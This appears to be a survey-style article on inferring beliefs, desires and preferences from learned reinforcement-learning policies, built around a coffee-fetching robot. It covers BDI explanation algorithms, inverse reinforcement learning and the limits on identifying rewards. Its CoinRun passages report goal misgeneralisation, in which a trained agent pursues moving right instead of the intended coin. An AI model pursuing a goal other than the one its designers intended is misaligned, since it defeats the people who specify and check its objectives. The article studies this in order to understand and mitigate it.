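# Deriving belief-desire explanations from learned policies

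## What a belief-desire explanation contains, and what a learned policy lacks

A belief-desire explanation accounts for an action by citing what the agent believed, wanted and preferred. For example, a man takes an umbrella because he thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have written programs with explicit beliefs and goals that the program can print on request. Nobody writes beliefs or goals into a machine that learns by trial and error, so anyone who wants to explain its actions in these terms must first derive them from its behaviour, the numbers inside it, or the history of its training.

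### Policies and rewards

An office robot that fetches coffee is at each moment in some *state*, which covers its position, its camera readings and whether its gripper holds a cup. It can take one of several *actions*, such as turning left or closing the gripper. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Textbooks write this probability as π(a | s).

In reinforcement learning the designers do not write the policy. They write a *reward*, a number that scores each step, and an algorithm adjusts the policy over many trials so that the total goes up. Later reward usually counts for less, so the algorithm tries to raise the expected value of

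r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that the designers give 10 points for a delivered cup and take away 0.1 for every second the trip lasts. A 40-second trip to the kitchen earns 10 − 4 = 6 points, and a 90-second trip to a coffee shop earns 10 − 9 = 1. Once the robot has stumbled on both trips, the algorithm will make the kitchen trip more probable. How the coffee tastes has no effect on the score.

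In most current systems, the policy is a neural network. It takes the state as a list of numbers, transforms it through layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs action probabilities. Training changes the multipliers, or weights, of which there may be thousands or billions. No weight is labelled "coffee", and the algorithm needs no list of goals, because it only nudges each weight in whatever direction raises the reward. The reward can't replace such a list, because it belongs to the training program and the finished robot runs without it. Some methods also train an estimate of future reward for each action, which is probably the closest thing to a preference in the system. But scores of 6 for the kitchen and 1 for the shop don't show whether distance, price or a slow lift made the difference.

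Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, sort agents by how they arrive at an action. Deliberative agents plan with a symbolic model of the world. Reactive agents have no world model and respond to each stimulus, one action at a time. The review classes model-free reinforcement learning, in which the designers supply no model of how the world responds to actions, as reactive. That describes the design fairly, but only empirical work can show whether training has built something inside the network that works like a goal or a plan.

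### Reasons and causes

People explain some behaviour by giving reasons and some by giving causes. Malle, Knobe and Nelson, in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, illustrate the difference with a student, Anne, who studied all night because she wanted to do well in a test, and felt nervous about the results because she wanted to do well. The same words after "because" give a reason for her studying and a cause of her nervousness. Anne chose to study in light of her desire to do well, whereas that desire made her nervous without any choice on her part.

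According to Malle and colleagues, explaining an action by citing a reason makes two assumptions. The first, subjectivity, is that the agent was aware of the reason and acted on it, whether or not it matched the facts. The second, rationality, is that the action follows from the agent's reasons by ordinary practical reasoning, in which the agent wants an outcome, believes an action will lead to it, and therefore intends that action.

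*F.EX* (Malle, 2000), a manual for classifying the explanations people give, divides reasons into desires, beliefs and *valuings*. Desires can be fulfilled, and beliefs can be true or false. Valuings, such as liking a piece of music or dreading a party, can't be fulfilled, true or false. Knobe and Malle report that explanations of intentional behaviour most commonly cite these three types of reason. Computer scientists who adopted the term "valuing" use it more narrowly, to mean a preference for one available option over another, cited as a reason for the choice. The word has that narrower sense from here on.

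Belief-desire explanations also include intentions, which people distinguish from desires. Malle (2005), in *Folk Theory of Mind*, lists three differences. A person can desire anything, including someone else's action, but can intend only their own actions. Intentions result from reasoning that takes desires as inputs. An intention also carries a commitment to act. To judge an action intentional, people look for a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action leads to that outcome, an intention to perform the action, the skill to carry it out, and awareness of doing so.

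Explanations of trained machines easily turn into what Malle and colleagues call a *causal history of reasons*, which explains an intentional act without giving the agent's reason for it. "Kim didn't vote because she is lazy" is an example, since Kim did not think "I am lazy, so I should stay at home". "The robot goes to the kitchen because kitchen trips earned more reward in training" works in much the same way. It may be true, but it includes nothing that the robot took into account at the time. A belief-desire model has to add what the robot registered about the cards, the colleagues and the money, and which option it favoured.

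On a strict reading of Malle's scheme, the robot may have no reasons. The coding manual classifies unconscious "reasons" as causes, and few people would say a coffee robot is aware. Engineers who borrow the scheme in effect drop the awareness condition and keep the rational link between beliefs, desires and action. That seems reasonable, though it leaves open what the scheme's terms refer to in a machine.

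### Agents with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 theory also centres on commitment. For Bratman, desires and intentions both move people to act, but an intention persists, and the person makes further plans around it. Someone who has decided to get coffee from the kitchen stops considering the shop at every corner and starts thinking about how to get a staff card.

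Programmers turned this into an architecture known as BDI, for belief, desire and intention. A BDI agent has beliefs (which may be false), goals, and a library of plans. The programmer writes the plans, each of which has a trigger, a condition for its use and a series of steps. The agent repeatedly takes in new events, updates its beliefs, finds the plans whose conditions now hold, commits to one, carries out a step, and drops any intention that has succeeded or become impossible.

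Erduran, in *Machine Learning for Cognitive BDI Agents*, regards hard coding an agent's properties as a basic drawback because it makes new capabilities difficult for the agent to learn. But it also makes the agent's actions much easier to explain. Sado and colleagues describe the usual practice, in which the agent logs its past mental states and actions, and an algorithm selects from this log the beliefs and goals behind a given action. They call this straightforward because the agent's reasoning is already symbolic.

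Explaining a BDI agent's decisions is straightforward only for someone who has the execution log. Davies and Esfandiari point out in *Ex-Plan* that even a BDI agent's decisions can be hard to interpret from its behaviour alone. Their method uses the text of the plans and a trace of the execution.

### How the coffee explanation works

*Why Bad Coffee?* by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, which summarises a 2021 journal article, gives the clearest worked example of an explanation with beliefs, desires and valuings. In the example, Jo, an academic visiting another university, is looking for coffee. The mechanism would be the same if the office robot took Jo's place.

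The mechanism starts from a *goal-plan tree*. The goal of getting coffee is at the top, and below it are three ways to get coffee, each with a condition that determines when it is available. Each option is also annotated with the quality of the coffee, its cost, and its distance from the starting point.

| Option | Open when | Steps, in order | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | a staff card is available | get a staff card, go to the kitchen, get coffee | bad | none |
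| Office | Ann, a colleague with a pod machine, is in | go to Ann's office, take a pod, get coffee | good | none |
| Shop | the agent has money | go to the shop, pay, get coffee | very good | high |

"Get a staff card" is itself a choice, between the agent's own card and a colleague's. The leaves of the tree are actions, and each can have a pre-condition (what must be true before it) and a post-condition (what is true after it). For example, the agent must be in the kitchen and have a card before it can get coffee there.

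Suppose the robot has its own card and money, a colleague's card is also available, and Ann is out. The robot fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee. Someone then asks why it fetched its own card. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) defines the answer as a set of factors that an algorithm can collect from the tree and the record of actions.

1. For desires, go up the tree from the action and keep every goal on the way except the choice points. A choice point says less than the option taken below it: "I want coffee" is less informative than "I want kitchen coffee". Above the robot's own card come "get a staff card" (a choice), "get kitchen coffee" (a sequence) and "get coffee" (a choice). One desire survives, for kitchen coffee.
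2. For the beliefs that made the action possible, take the pre-conditions of the action and of everything done before it, leaving out any that a necessary earlier step brought about. Add the conditions attached to the action and to the goals above it. This gives two beliefs: the robot has its own card, and a staff card is available.
3. For the beliefs that closed off other routes, look at each choice point above the action and find the options whose conditions failed. Ann was not in her office.
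4. For valuings, look at the same choice points and find the options that were open but that the robot passed over. It could have taken the colleague's card, so it preferred its own. It could have gone to the shop, so it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

That makes six factors: one desire, three beliefs and two valuings. The 2021 version could add two more kinds of factor. One is a forward link, such as going to the kitchen to be able to get coffee there. The other is a failed attempt. If Jo sets out for Ann's office, finds that Ann has left for a meeting and goes to the shop instead, the explanation of the shop trip includes Jo's failed attempt to get pod coffee.

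Most people who ask "why?" have an alternative in mind and don't need all six factors. Winikoff uses this alternative, called the *foil*, to filter them. Suppose someone asks why the robot fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*. The two actions share every goal above them, so the explanation omits the desire for kitchen coffee and the belief that some staff card was available. It also omits Ann's absence and the preference for kitchen coffee over the shop's, because these belong to a choice higher up the tree than the choice of card. The two remaining factors are that the robot has its own card and that it preferred its own to a colleague's.

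How much the filter removes depends on the foil. If the question is instead why the robot fetched its card rather than set off for the shop, the filter keeps all six factors, because those two paths diverge at the top of the tree. Even Ann's absence stays, although it has little to do with the shop. If the questioner names no foil, Winikoff's rule pools the answers for every valid foil, which in the coffee case again yields all six factors. The filter generally does better on larger trees. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the median contrastive explanation stayed about the same size once the full explanation exceeded ten factors.

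In step 4, the algorithm infers valuings from choices. Because the shop was open and the robot went to the kitchen, the algorithm concludes that the robot preferred the kitchen. Alone, "because it preferred the kitchen" adds little to the fact that the robot went there. The annotations in the table give the answer some content. Winikoff and colleagues describe a second algorithm that compares the options on quality, cost and distance and states the result in English. When the robot chooses the kitchen over the shop, this algorithm can report that the robot accepted poorer coffee, even though quality mattered most to it, because the kitchen was cheaper and closer. This explains the choice, but it depends on somebody having entered both the attributes and their order of importance.

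The explanation also depends on the type of each choice point. Winikoff distinguishes a free choice among open options from an ordered choice, in which the agent takes the first listed option whose condition holds, and from a choice among options that can never be open together. Only a free choice produces valuings. Suppose the top of the coffee tree were an ordered choice, with Ann's office first, the kitchen second and the shop last. With Ann out, the robot would act exactly as before, but the explanation would shrink to five factors, losing the preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. On this account, the robot never considered the shop. The actions are the same in both cases, so the explanations differ only because of a label a programmer put on the tree.

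### What the mechanism takes as given

A belief-desire explanation uses components that a BDI program contains from the start. For a robot with a learned policy, somebody has to find or build each one.

- *Predicates*, the true-or-false statements in which the tree and the explanation are written. "Ann is in her office" is one. The learned policy works on camera pixels and wheel positions, so somebody has to choose the statements and write a test for each.
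- The goal tree. A BDI programmer wrote "get kitchen coffee" as a unit with three steps. The learned policy gives a probability for each small movement, thousands of them per trip, with no mark where one sub-goal ends and the next begins.
- The conditions on each option. The program checks for a staff card before it selects the kitchen plan. A network may have picked up that dependence, or it may have learned to rely on something that merely went along with it in training.
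- The preferences, with the attributes they rest on and the order of those attributes.
- The agent's current beliefs. An observer can look into Ann's office and see whether Ann is there. That establishes the fact, whereas the explanation needs what the robot took to be the fact. If the robot wrongly registered Ann as absent, then her absence belongs in the explanation and her presence does not.

Preferences raise a separate difficulty because learned policies are often probabilistic. Suppose that in the situation above the policy makes the robot fetch its own card with probability 0.90, fetch the colleague's with probability 0.07 and set off for the shop with probability 0.03 (invented numbers). Winikoff's rule derives a preference from a single choice. When the robot fetches a card, the rule would therefore give a preference for the robot's own card about thirteen times in fourteen and the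 opposite preference otherwise, even though the policy stays the same. A belief-desire model of such a policy needs a notion of preference that summarises many choices and probably comes in degrees.

The pieces also depend on one another, so a gap in the vocabulary can produce a false statement about what the robot prefers. Suppose the shop closes early on Fridays and the vocabulary has no predicate for opening hours. On Friday afternoon the robot has money in its account but goes to the kitchen. By step 4 the shop counts as open, so the explanation cites a preference for kitchen coffee. The correct explanation was the robot's belief that the shop was shut, but nothing in the output would alert the listener to the error.

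### Three kinds of access

What an investigator can do about these gaps depends on what they are able to inspect.

The user of a finished product can usually observe only its behaviour. They can note which action the robot took in which situation, and may be able to set up situations of their own, such as a morning with Ann in her office and no staff cards about. Montese, in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, calls understanding an agent purely from its observed behaviour "not an easy hill to climb", especially when the explanations are meant to be reliable. Still, this is the most widely available evidence, and it needs no cooperation from the manufacturer. The preprint of Winikoff's 2026 paper closes by suggesting that the coffee mechanism might extend to agents without any BDI program through *policy graphs*. These are graphs built from observation, whose nodes are situations described by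 predicates and whose edges give the observed probabilities of actions and outcomes.

An auditor with a copy of the network can also record its activations, the numbers that pass between layers while the robot works, and look for a pattern that is present when Ann is in her office and absent when she is out. They can then overwrite that pattern and watch what the robot does, an experiment they could not run by observing behaviour alone. But the activations, like the weights, are unlabelled, so the auditor still has to supply the predicates.

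The developer can have a third kind of evidence from the training process, including the reward, the situations the robot practised in, and copies of the network saved during training. A developer who plans ahead can record extra information during training, or change the training so that the network is easier to describe afterwards. Most of this is causal history in Malle's classification. If the reward penalised every second, the robot probably favours short trips, but it may not. If the kitchen was always both the nearest and the brightest room in training, the reward does not determine whether the robot learned to head for the nearest room or the brightest one.

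### Two readings of success

Suppose an investigator has filled the gaps and built a complete belief-desire model of the coffee robot. Philosophers disagree about what would make the model correct.

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argues that a system has the beliefs and desires we attribute to it if attributing them reliably predicts its behaviour over a wide range of situations, and that no further fact about its internals could show otherwise. He calls this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*. One can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics or its design, but it is usually quickest to treat it as a player that wants to win, knows the position and will pick a sensible move. Some work on opaque agents adopts a version of this view. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (2024) describes the aim as understanding such systems "as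 if they possessed beliefs, desires, and intentions".

Realists such as Jerry Fodor set a stricter requirement, holding that beliefs and desires are states inside the agent and that they explain an action only if they caused it. Donald Davidson had argued for the causal condition in 1963. He pointed out that a person may have an excellent reason for doing something and yet do it for another reason, and he held that the reason they acted on is the one that caused the action. On the realist view, "it went to the kitchen because it believed that Ann was out" is true of the robot only if some state of the network represents Ann's absence and helped to cause the turn towards the kitchen.

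For a BDI agent, the disagreement makes little practical difference, at least for beliefs. The program uses the belief-store entry that Ann is out to select a plan, and the explanation quotes that same entry.

The two readings can give different verdicts on a learned policy. If Ann always switches off the light when she leaves, a robot may learn to go to the kitchen whenever the window in her door is dark. A model that attributes to the robot the belief that Ann is out then predicts every trip, and so does a model that mentions only the light. If Ann one day sits in the dark, the robot still goes to the kitchen. The belief model can explain this trip by adding that the robot was mistaken about Ann, while the light model needs no addition. Dennett would probably not be troubled, since he accepted that two different interpretations might fit the same behaviour equally well. A realist would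 say that at most one of the two models describes what caused the robot's trips, and would look for a state that tracks Ann herself, for instance one that also responds to her voice or to her coat on the hook.

The Dennettian's standard of predictive success can be easy to meet. A thermostat behaves as though it wanted the room at twenty degrees, and Malle notes that people apply the categories of agent and action even to triangles moving about on a screen. The Dennettian therefore needs to say how much a belief-desire model must predict, and how much better than a plainer description it must do, before its success justifies attributing beliefs and desires. The realist's demand, by contrast, may be too strict. If a network spreads the information about Ann over thousands of numbers that also serve other purposes, it is unclear what would count as finding the belief, and a robot that handles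 Ann's comings and goings perfectly well could fail the test because no distinct part of its network stores that information.

The two readings require different evidence. Behaviour can support the predictive reading if the model forecasts it accurately in situations its builders had not seen. Testing the realist reading requires an intervention, in which researchers hold the camera image fixed, change the internal state that supposedly stands for Ann's absence, and see whether the robot now heads for her office. A building manager who is about to put the office lights on a timer needs that experiment, but a colleague who only wants to know where the robot will go next does not.

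## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about beliefs and desires

Suppose the coffee robot has money and a staff card, and it goes to the shop. The shop never runs out, and a cup from there is worth 4 to the robot (the numbers in this example are invented). Two very different belief-desire models predict this trip.

| Model | Worth of kitchen coffee | Robot's estimate of the chance of getting it | Expected worth of the kitchen trip |
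|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the machine | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Dislikes the coffee | 3 | 1 | 3 |

In the first model, the robot likes kitchen coffee best but expects the machine to be broken. In the second, it expects the machine to work but places a low value on the coffee. In both models, the kitchen has an expected value of 3 and the shop 4, so the robot goes to the shop. Any value and probability that multiply to 3 would fit this behaviour equally well.

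A manager who wants fewer shop trips should get the machine repaired in the first case and buy better beans in the second. Winikoff's rule for valuings doesn't distinguish the two cases. Because the kitchen was open and the robot passed it over, the rule implies that the robot prefers shop coffee to kitchen coffee, but under the first model it prefers kitchen coffee.

More observations may not help either. If the shop's coffee gets worse, the robot in both models switches to the kitchen once a shop cup is worth less than 3. An observer could use this switch to measure the product very precisely and still learn nothing about the two factors.

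In their survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) show by counting that the problem is general. In a toy office with 10 situations and 3 actions, a policy has 20 free numbers, two probabilities per situation, since the three must sum to 1. A reward for every action in every situation takes 30 numbers, beliefs about where each action leads take another 270, and the discount factor adds one. The 20 known numbers can't determine the 301 unknown ones without further assumptions.

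### Working backwards from actions to rewards

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the standard method for inferring what an agent wants. It works back from a policy to a reward that would produce it, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms in 2000, and most later work has been aimed at human behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that the method needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent gets from its reward to its actions.

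Three behavioural models dominate. Write Q(s, a) for the total future reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s.

- *Optimality*: the agent always takes an action with the highest Q.
- *Boltzmann rationality*: the agent usually takes good actions and sometimes worse ones, with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). The number β sets how sharply it discriminates.
- *Maximal causal entropy*: the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. This leads to the same exponential formula, with a Q that includes the bonus.

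Under the exponential formula, the ratio of two action probabilities gives a difference in Q:

ln [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

This gives the graded preferences needed to explain a probabilistic policy. The robot fetched its own card with probability 0.90, fetched a colleague's with 0.07, and set off for the shop with 0.03. At β = 1, these probabilities imply that it values fetching its own card 2.6 points above fetching the colleague's and 3.4 above going to the shop. An agent that never errs reveals less, because if the robot always fetched its own card, the observer would learn that it preferred this option but not by how much.

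The formula suits some learned policies quite well, because several training methods include the randomness bonus and so are designed to produce this kind of policy. But Rawat and Rust describe another reading, common in economics, on which the agent always picks its best option and only looks random because the observer can't see everything it sees. The 7 per cent of trips with a colleague's card might all fall on mornings when a trolley blocks the robot's own locker. If the observer's vocabulary has no predicate for trolleys, the observer will mistake this definite reason for a weak preference.

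### Rewards that no behaviour can tell apart

Even an observer who knows the whole policy, the environment, the discount factor and the right behavioural model can't recover a unique reward. The simplest reason is *scaling*. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number scales every total equally, so the ranking of policies stays the same. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, doubling the rewards and halving β leaves every probability unchanged.

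*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999, is less obvious. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and define a new reward for moving from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a trip through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential except Φ(s₀) is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is −Φ(s₀) as long as the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. Every trip from the same starting point therefore gains or loses the same amount. Each Q(s, a) falls by Φ(s) whatever the action, so the differences between actions don't change, and the policy depends only on those differences.

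For example, suppose the robot steps into the corridor and then into the kitchen, where it gets coffee worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the trip is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the corridor has a potential of 5 and everything else has 0, entering the corridor earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and getting the coffee earns 10 − 5 = 5. The trip is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, but the robot now seems to want to be in the corridor almost as much as it wants coffee.

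Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showed that for a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising agent with a known β, the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and one further change, which they call *S′-redistribution*. This applies when an action has several possible outcomes, since only the average reward over the outcomes affects the choice. If a machine dispenses espresso or filter coffee with equal probability, a robot that values them at 8 and 2 will use it as often as one that values both at 5. For an agent that always acts optimally, an even larger set of rewards fits the policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the shaping result from finite sets of states to much more general ones, so it also applies to a robot with continuous sensor readings.

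Skalse and colleagues also consider an ambiguity harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result for that purpose. Rawat and Rust describe how Google researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The researchers needed good routes, so it didn't matter which of the equivalent rewards they had found.

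When the purpose is to explain what an agent wanted, whether a change to the reward matters depends on the claim being made. Scaling is harmless unless someone wants to compare two robots or say how strong a desire is. Redistribution matters if the listener asks whether the robot prefers espresso. Potential shaping is harmless for "it preferred the kitchen trip to the shop trip", because both trips start from the same place, but not for statements about what the robot wanted along the way.

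Rawat and Rust point out that, with β set to 1, one can always take the logarithm of the policy itself, ln π(a | s), as the reward. This is an extreme case of shaping. The reward fits the behaviour perfectly and differs from the true reward only by a shaping term, averaged over the states to which each action may lead. Under this reward, the robot turns left because it wants to turn left there, then goes forward because it wants to go forward, and a desire for coffee plays no part in the explanation. Behaviour in a single fixed environment therefore can't show which things the robot wants for their own sake and which it wants as a means, a distinction the goal-plan tree depends on.

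One response is to prefer sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses sparsity as one criterion for choosing among the rewards that fit the behaviour. In the corridor example, this criterion would favour a single reward for coffee. Sparsity seems a sensible default for explanations, though a robot could want several things.

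### When the agent's rationality is unknown

So far the observer has known how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They split an agent into a reward and a *planner*, which is any rule that maps a reward to a policy. The planner contains all the agent's competence, biases and mistakes, including its false beliefs. The observer knows the policy and the environment completely and has to infer which planner and reward produced the policy.

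Without further assumptions, every reward is possible. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that connects them, if only one that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. The natural reply is to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and argue that three absurd pairs are among the simplest. Applied to the coffee robot, they are:

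- a robot that wants nothing, with a planner that outputs its policy regardless;
- a robot that wants, at each moment, to do exactly what it does, with a planner that takes whatever is most rewarding right now;
- a robot that wants, at each moment, not to do what it does, with a planner that always picks the worst option.

Any planner-reward pair that fits the policy also generates it, by running the planner on the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each absurd pair takes only a few extra lines of code once the policy is given, so its complexity is close to that minimum. A fourth construction, which puts a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner of the correct pair, is more troubling. It describes a robot that hates coffee and always acts against its own desires. This robot behaves identically, and its description is only slightly more complex than the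 correct one, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a desire from its opposite.

These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as negation are short. Without that assumption, one could invent a language in which the right answer has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, citing the intricacy of human biases and people's disagreements about what counts as rational. This support is weaker for a coffee robot, whose true planner may be fairly simple, but the sign-flip argument still applies to it in full.

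They propose solving this by adding *normative assumptions* about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which desires are plausible. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want. For a trained machine, the training also provides evidence beyond the machine's behaviour. Anyone who knows that an algorithm adjusted the robot for weeks to raise a score has good reason to dismiss the perverse planner.

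In practice, an investigator's behavioural model is usually only roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward ranks policies differently from the true one. With the Boltzmann model, the ranking stays correct even if β is wrong. If the observer only needs to know which policies are best, the Boltzmann model also works for any agent that takes every action sometimes and its best actions most often. The optimality model is not robust to any error, and none of the three standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of where actions lead.

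Skalse and Abate's follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that a small error of this kind can do considerable harm, though they had earlier supposed it would do only a little. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, if the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in reverse. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one.

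Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the observer assumes a discount of 0.90, but the robot's is actually 0.91. At the observer's discount, adding 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward doesn't change the optimal policy. At the robot's discount, the same addition equals a neutral shaping term, 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s), plus a remainder of −0.01Φ(s′). If the corridor has a potential of 5,000, the remainder is a penalty of 50 for entering it, which outweighs the 10 points for coffee.

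The same holds for errors about where actions lead. This result is more worrying for an explainer, because the agent acts on its beliefs about where its actions lead. An observer who is slightly wrong about those beliefs may, in the worst case, attribute desires to the agent that have almost nothing to do with its real ones.

These are worst cases, and few investigators would propose a potential as large as 5,000 for a corridor. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the candidate rewards can remove the problem. For instance, a wrong discount factor does no harm if only one transition earns any reward. The developer of a trained robot can also look up the discount factor, which nobody can do for a person.

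### The coin at the end of the level

Knowing the training reward is not enough to establish what a robot wants. The best-known evidence comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and pits, and scores only by reaching a coin, which earns 10 points. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so everything the network did fitted either a desire to get the coin or a desire to get to the right-hand end.

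The researchers then put the coin in random places. The character still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the skills carry over to new situations but the intended goal doesn't.

"Get to the end" could mean "move right" or "reach the wall", so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. It passed through all 114 times it reached the wall, which favours "move right". In a maze experiment, they trained a network to find a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. An observer who had words for "line" and "gem" but not for colours would have misdescribed its goal.

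Even in CoinRun, the evidence for a single desire is not entirely conclusive. Langosco and colleagues found that the network missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have missed an invisible one. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues ran their own version of the experiment and found that the trained policy collected 59.13 per cent of coins, against 55.50 per cent for a policy that moves right at random heights. They attributed the gap to skill at avoiding hazards, and showed the character jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. "Move right" clearly describes the behaviour better than "get the coin", but a weak desire for the coin is hard to rule out.

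A little variety in training changes what the network pursues. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels, the network became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the network to pursue coins anywhere.

Armstrong and colleagues did not change the training levels. Their algorithm used unrewarded footage from the new levels to construct two candidate rewards that both fitted the training data, and showed a person an example of each. The person picked the coin, and this one bit of input served as a normative assumption. Further training on the chosen candidate raised the collection rate to 71.70 per cent. Without the person's choice, a network trained on the average of both candidates reached 65.42 per cent.

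*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about this phenomenon. It calls a level *distinguishing* if pursuing the wrong goal there reduces reward. Suppose the best possible score in each level is at most 1, and training stops once the average score is within 0.02 of the best achievable. If no more than 2 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can meet this stopping condition. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy, and the network trained with randomly placed coins in 2 per cent of levels mostly did better.

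Their remedy is an adversary that keeps choosing the levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best one. This rules out the wrong goal in theory, and it helped in their experiments but didn't always succeed. An investigator who wants to explain a finished policy could similarly search for situations in which two candidate desires would lead to different actions.

### What narrows the set

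The most direct way to tell apart rewards that explain the same behaviour is to change the environment. If someone blocks the corridor, a robot that wants coffee should look for another way round, while one that wanted each step for its own sake has no reason to. Such a change can expose a reward like the logarithm of the policy, which scores an action without regard to where it leads. The shaping term inside that reward is an average over where actions led in the old environment, so the reward usually predicts different behaviour from the true one once the dynamics change. Changing the environment can't expose a shaping term that depends on the state the robot actually reaches, because such a term leaves behaviour the same however the environment works. For rewards that depend only on the state and the action, Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently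 different dynamics determines the reward up to an added constant. The proof assumes that the behavioural model is right and that the agent knows how each environment works. No such test can distinguish Armstrong and Mindermann's sign-flipped robot from the normal one, because the two behave the same way in all environments.

An investigator can separate beliefs from desires by changing what the agent can observe. Suppose the kitchen coffee machine has a lamp that lights when the machine works, and the robot has learned what the lamp means. When the lamp is on, the robot that doubted the machine now expects 10 from the kitchen and goes there, while the robot that disliked the coffee still expects 3 and goes to the shop. A single trip is enough to distinguish them, which no change to the shop could do. A trip to the shop is weaker evidence than a trip to the kitchen, because a robot that doubted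 the machine would also go to the shop if it had not learned what the lamp means.

Assumptions can also narrow down the possible explanations. Economists often assume *rational expectations*, which means that the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities. For a trained policy, this is plausible in situations that came up often in training, but much less so after a recent change, such as the coffee machine breaking down last week. Another common assumption fixes the reward of one action in every state, such as zero for standing still. Given the agent's beliefs and discount factor, one can then compute the remaining rewards. But Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed value is wrong, the model will still fit the observed policy perfectly and may mispredict what happens when circumstances change. One can also assume the desire and solve for the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional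 tennis players in which researchers assumed that the server's reward was winning the game and inferred what the servers believed about their chances with each type of serve.

Langosco and colleagues show how a modest assumption can help distinguish agents that have goals from agents that have none. In a small grid world, they calculated the probability that a path came from an agent trying to reach a particular square rather than from an arbitrary policy with no goal. The probability was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for a path from a policy that had memorised one route and wandered at random elsewhere. The method needs a list of possible goals in advance, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger worlds.

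Access to the network's internals adds evidence that behaviour can't provide, but that evidence must be interpreted carefully. In the CoinRun system, one part chose actions and another, the critic, estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. Yet the part that chose actions sent the character straight through that wall when it could. Someone who inferred the system's desires from the critic would have concluded that it wanted to reach the wall, and would have wrongly predicted what it did next. A value estimate also combines belief and desire, as a choice does. The estimate for the kitchen trip would be 3 whether the robot doubted the machine or disliked the coffee, so an auditor would need separate internal evidence of whether the robot registers the machine as working.

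## Building the symbolic structure: predicates, action rules and plans

For a learned policy, an investigator has to construct the predicates, action rules and goal tree from recordings, experiments in a simulator or the users' own words.

### Choosing the predicates

Hand-written predicates are the usual starting point. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) builds on a 2017 method by Hayes and Shah. In that method, a person writes the predicates, and a program uses them to build a policy graph from recordings of the agent. The program replaces each recorded state with the list of predicates that hold in it. It can then use the graph to answer questions such as "When do you go to the kitchen?" or "What will you do when Ann is out?" An answer might be that the robot goes to the kitchen when it has a card and Ann is out, which gives the conditions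 for the action but not its purpose.

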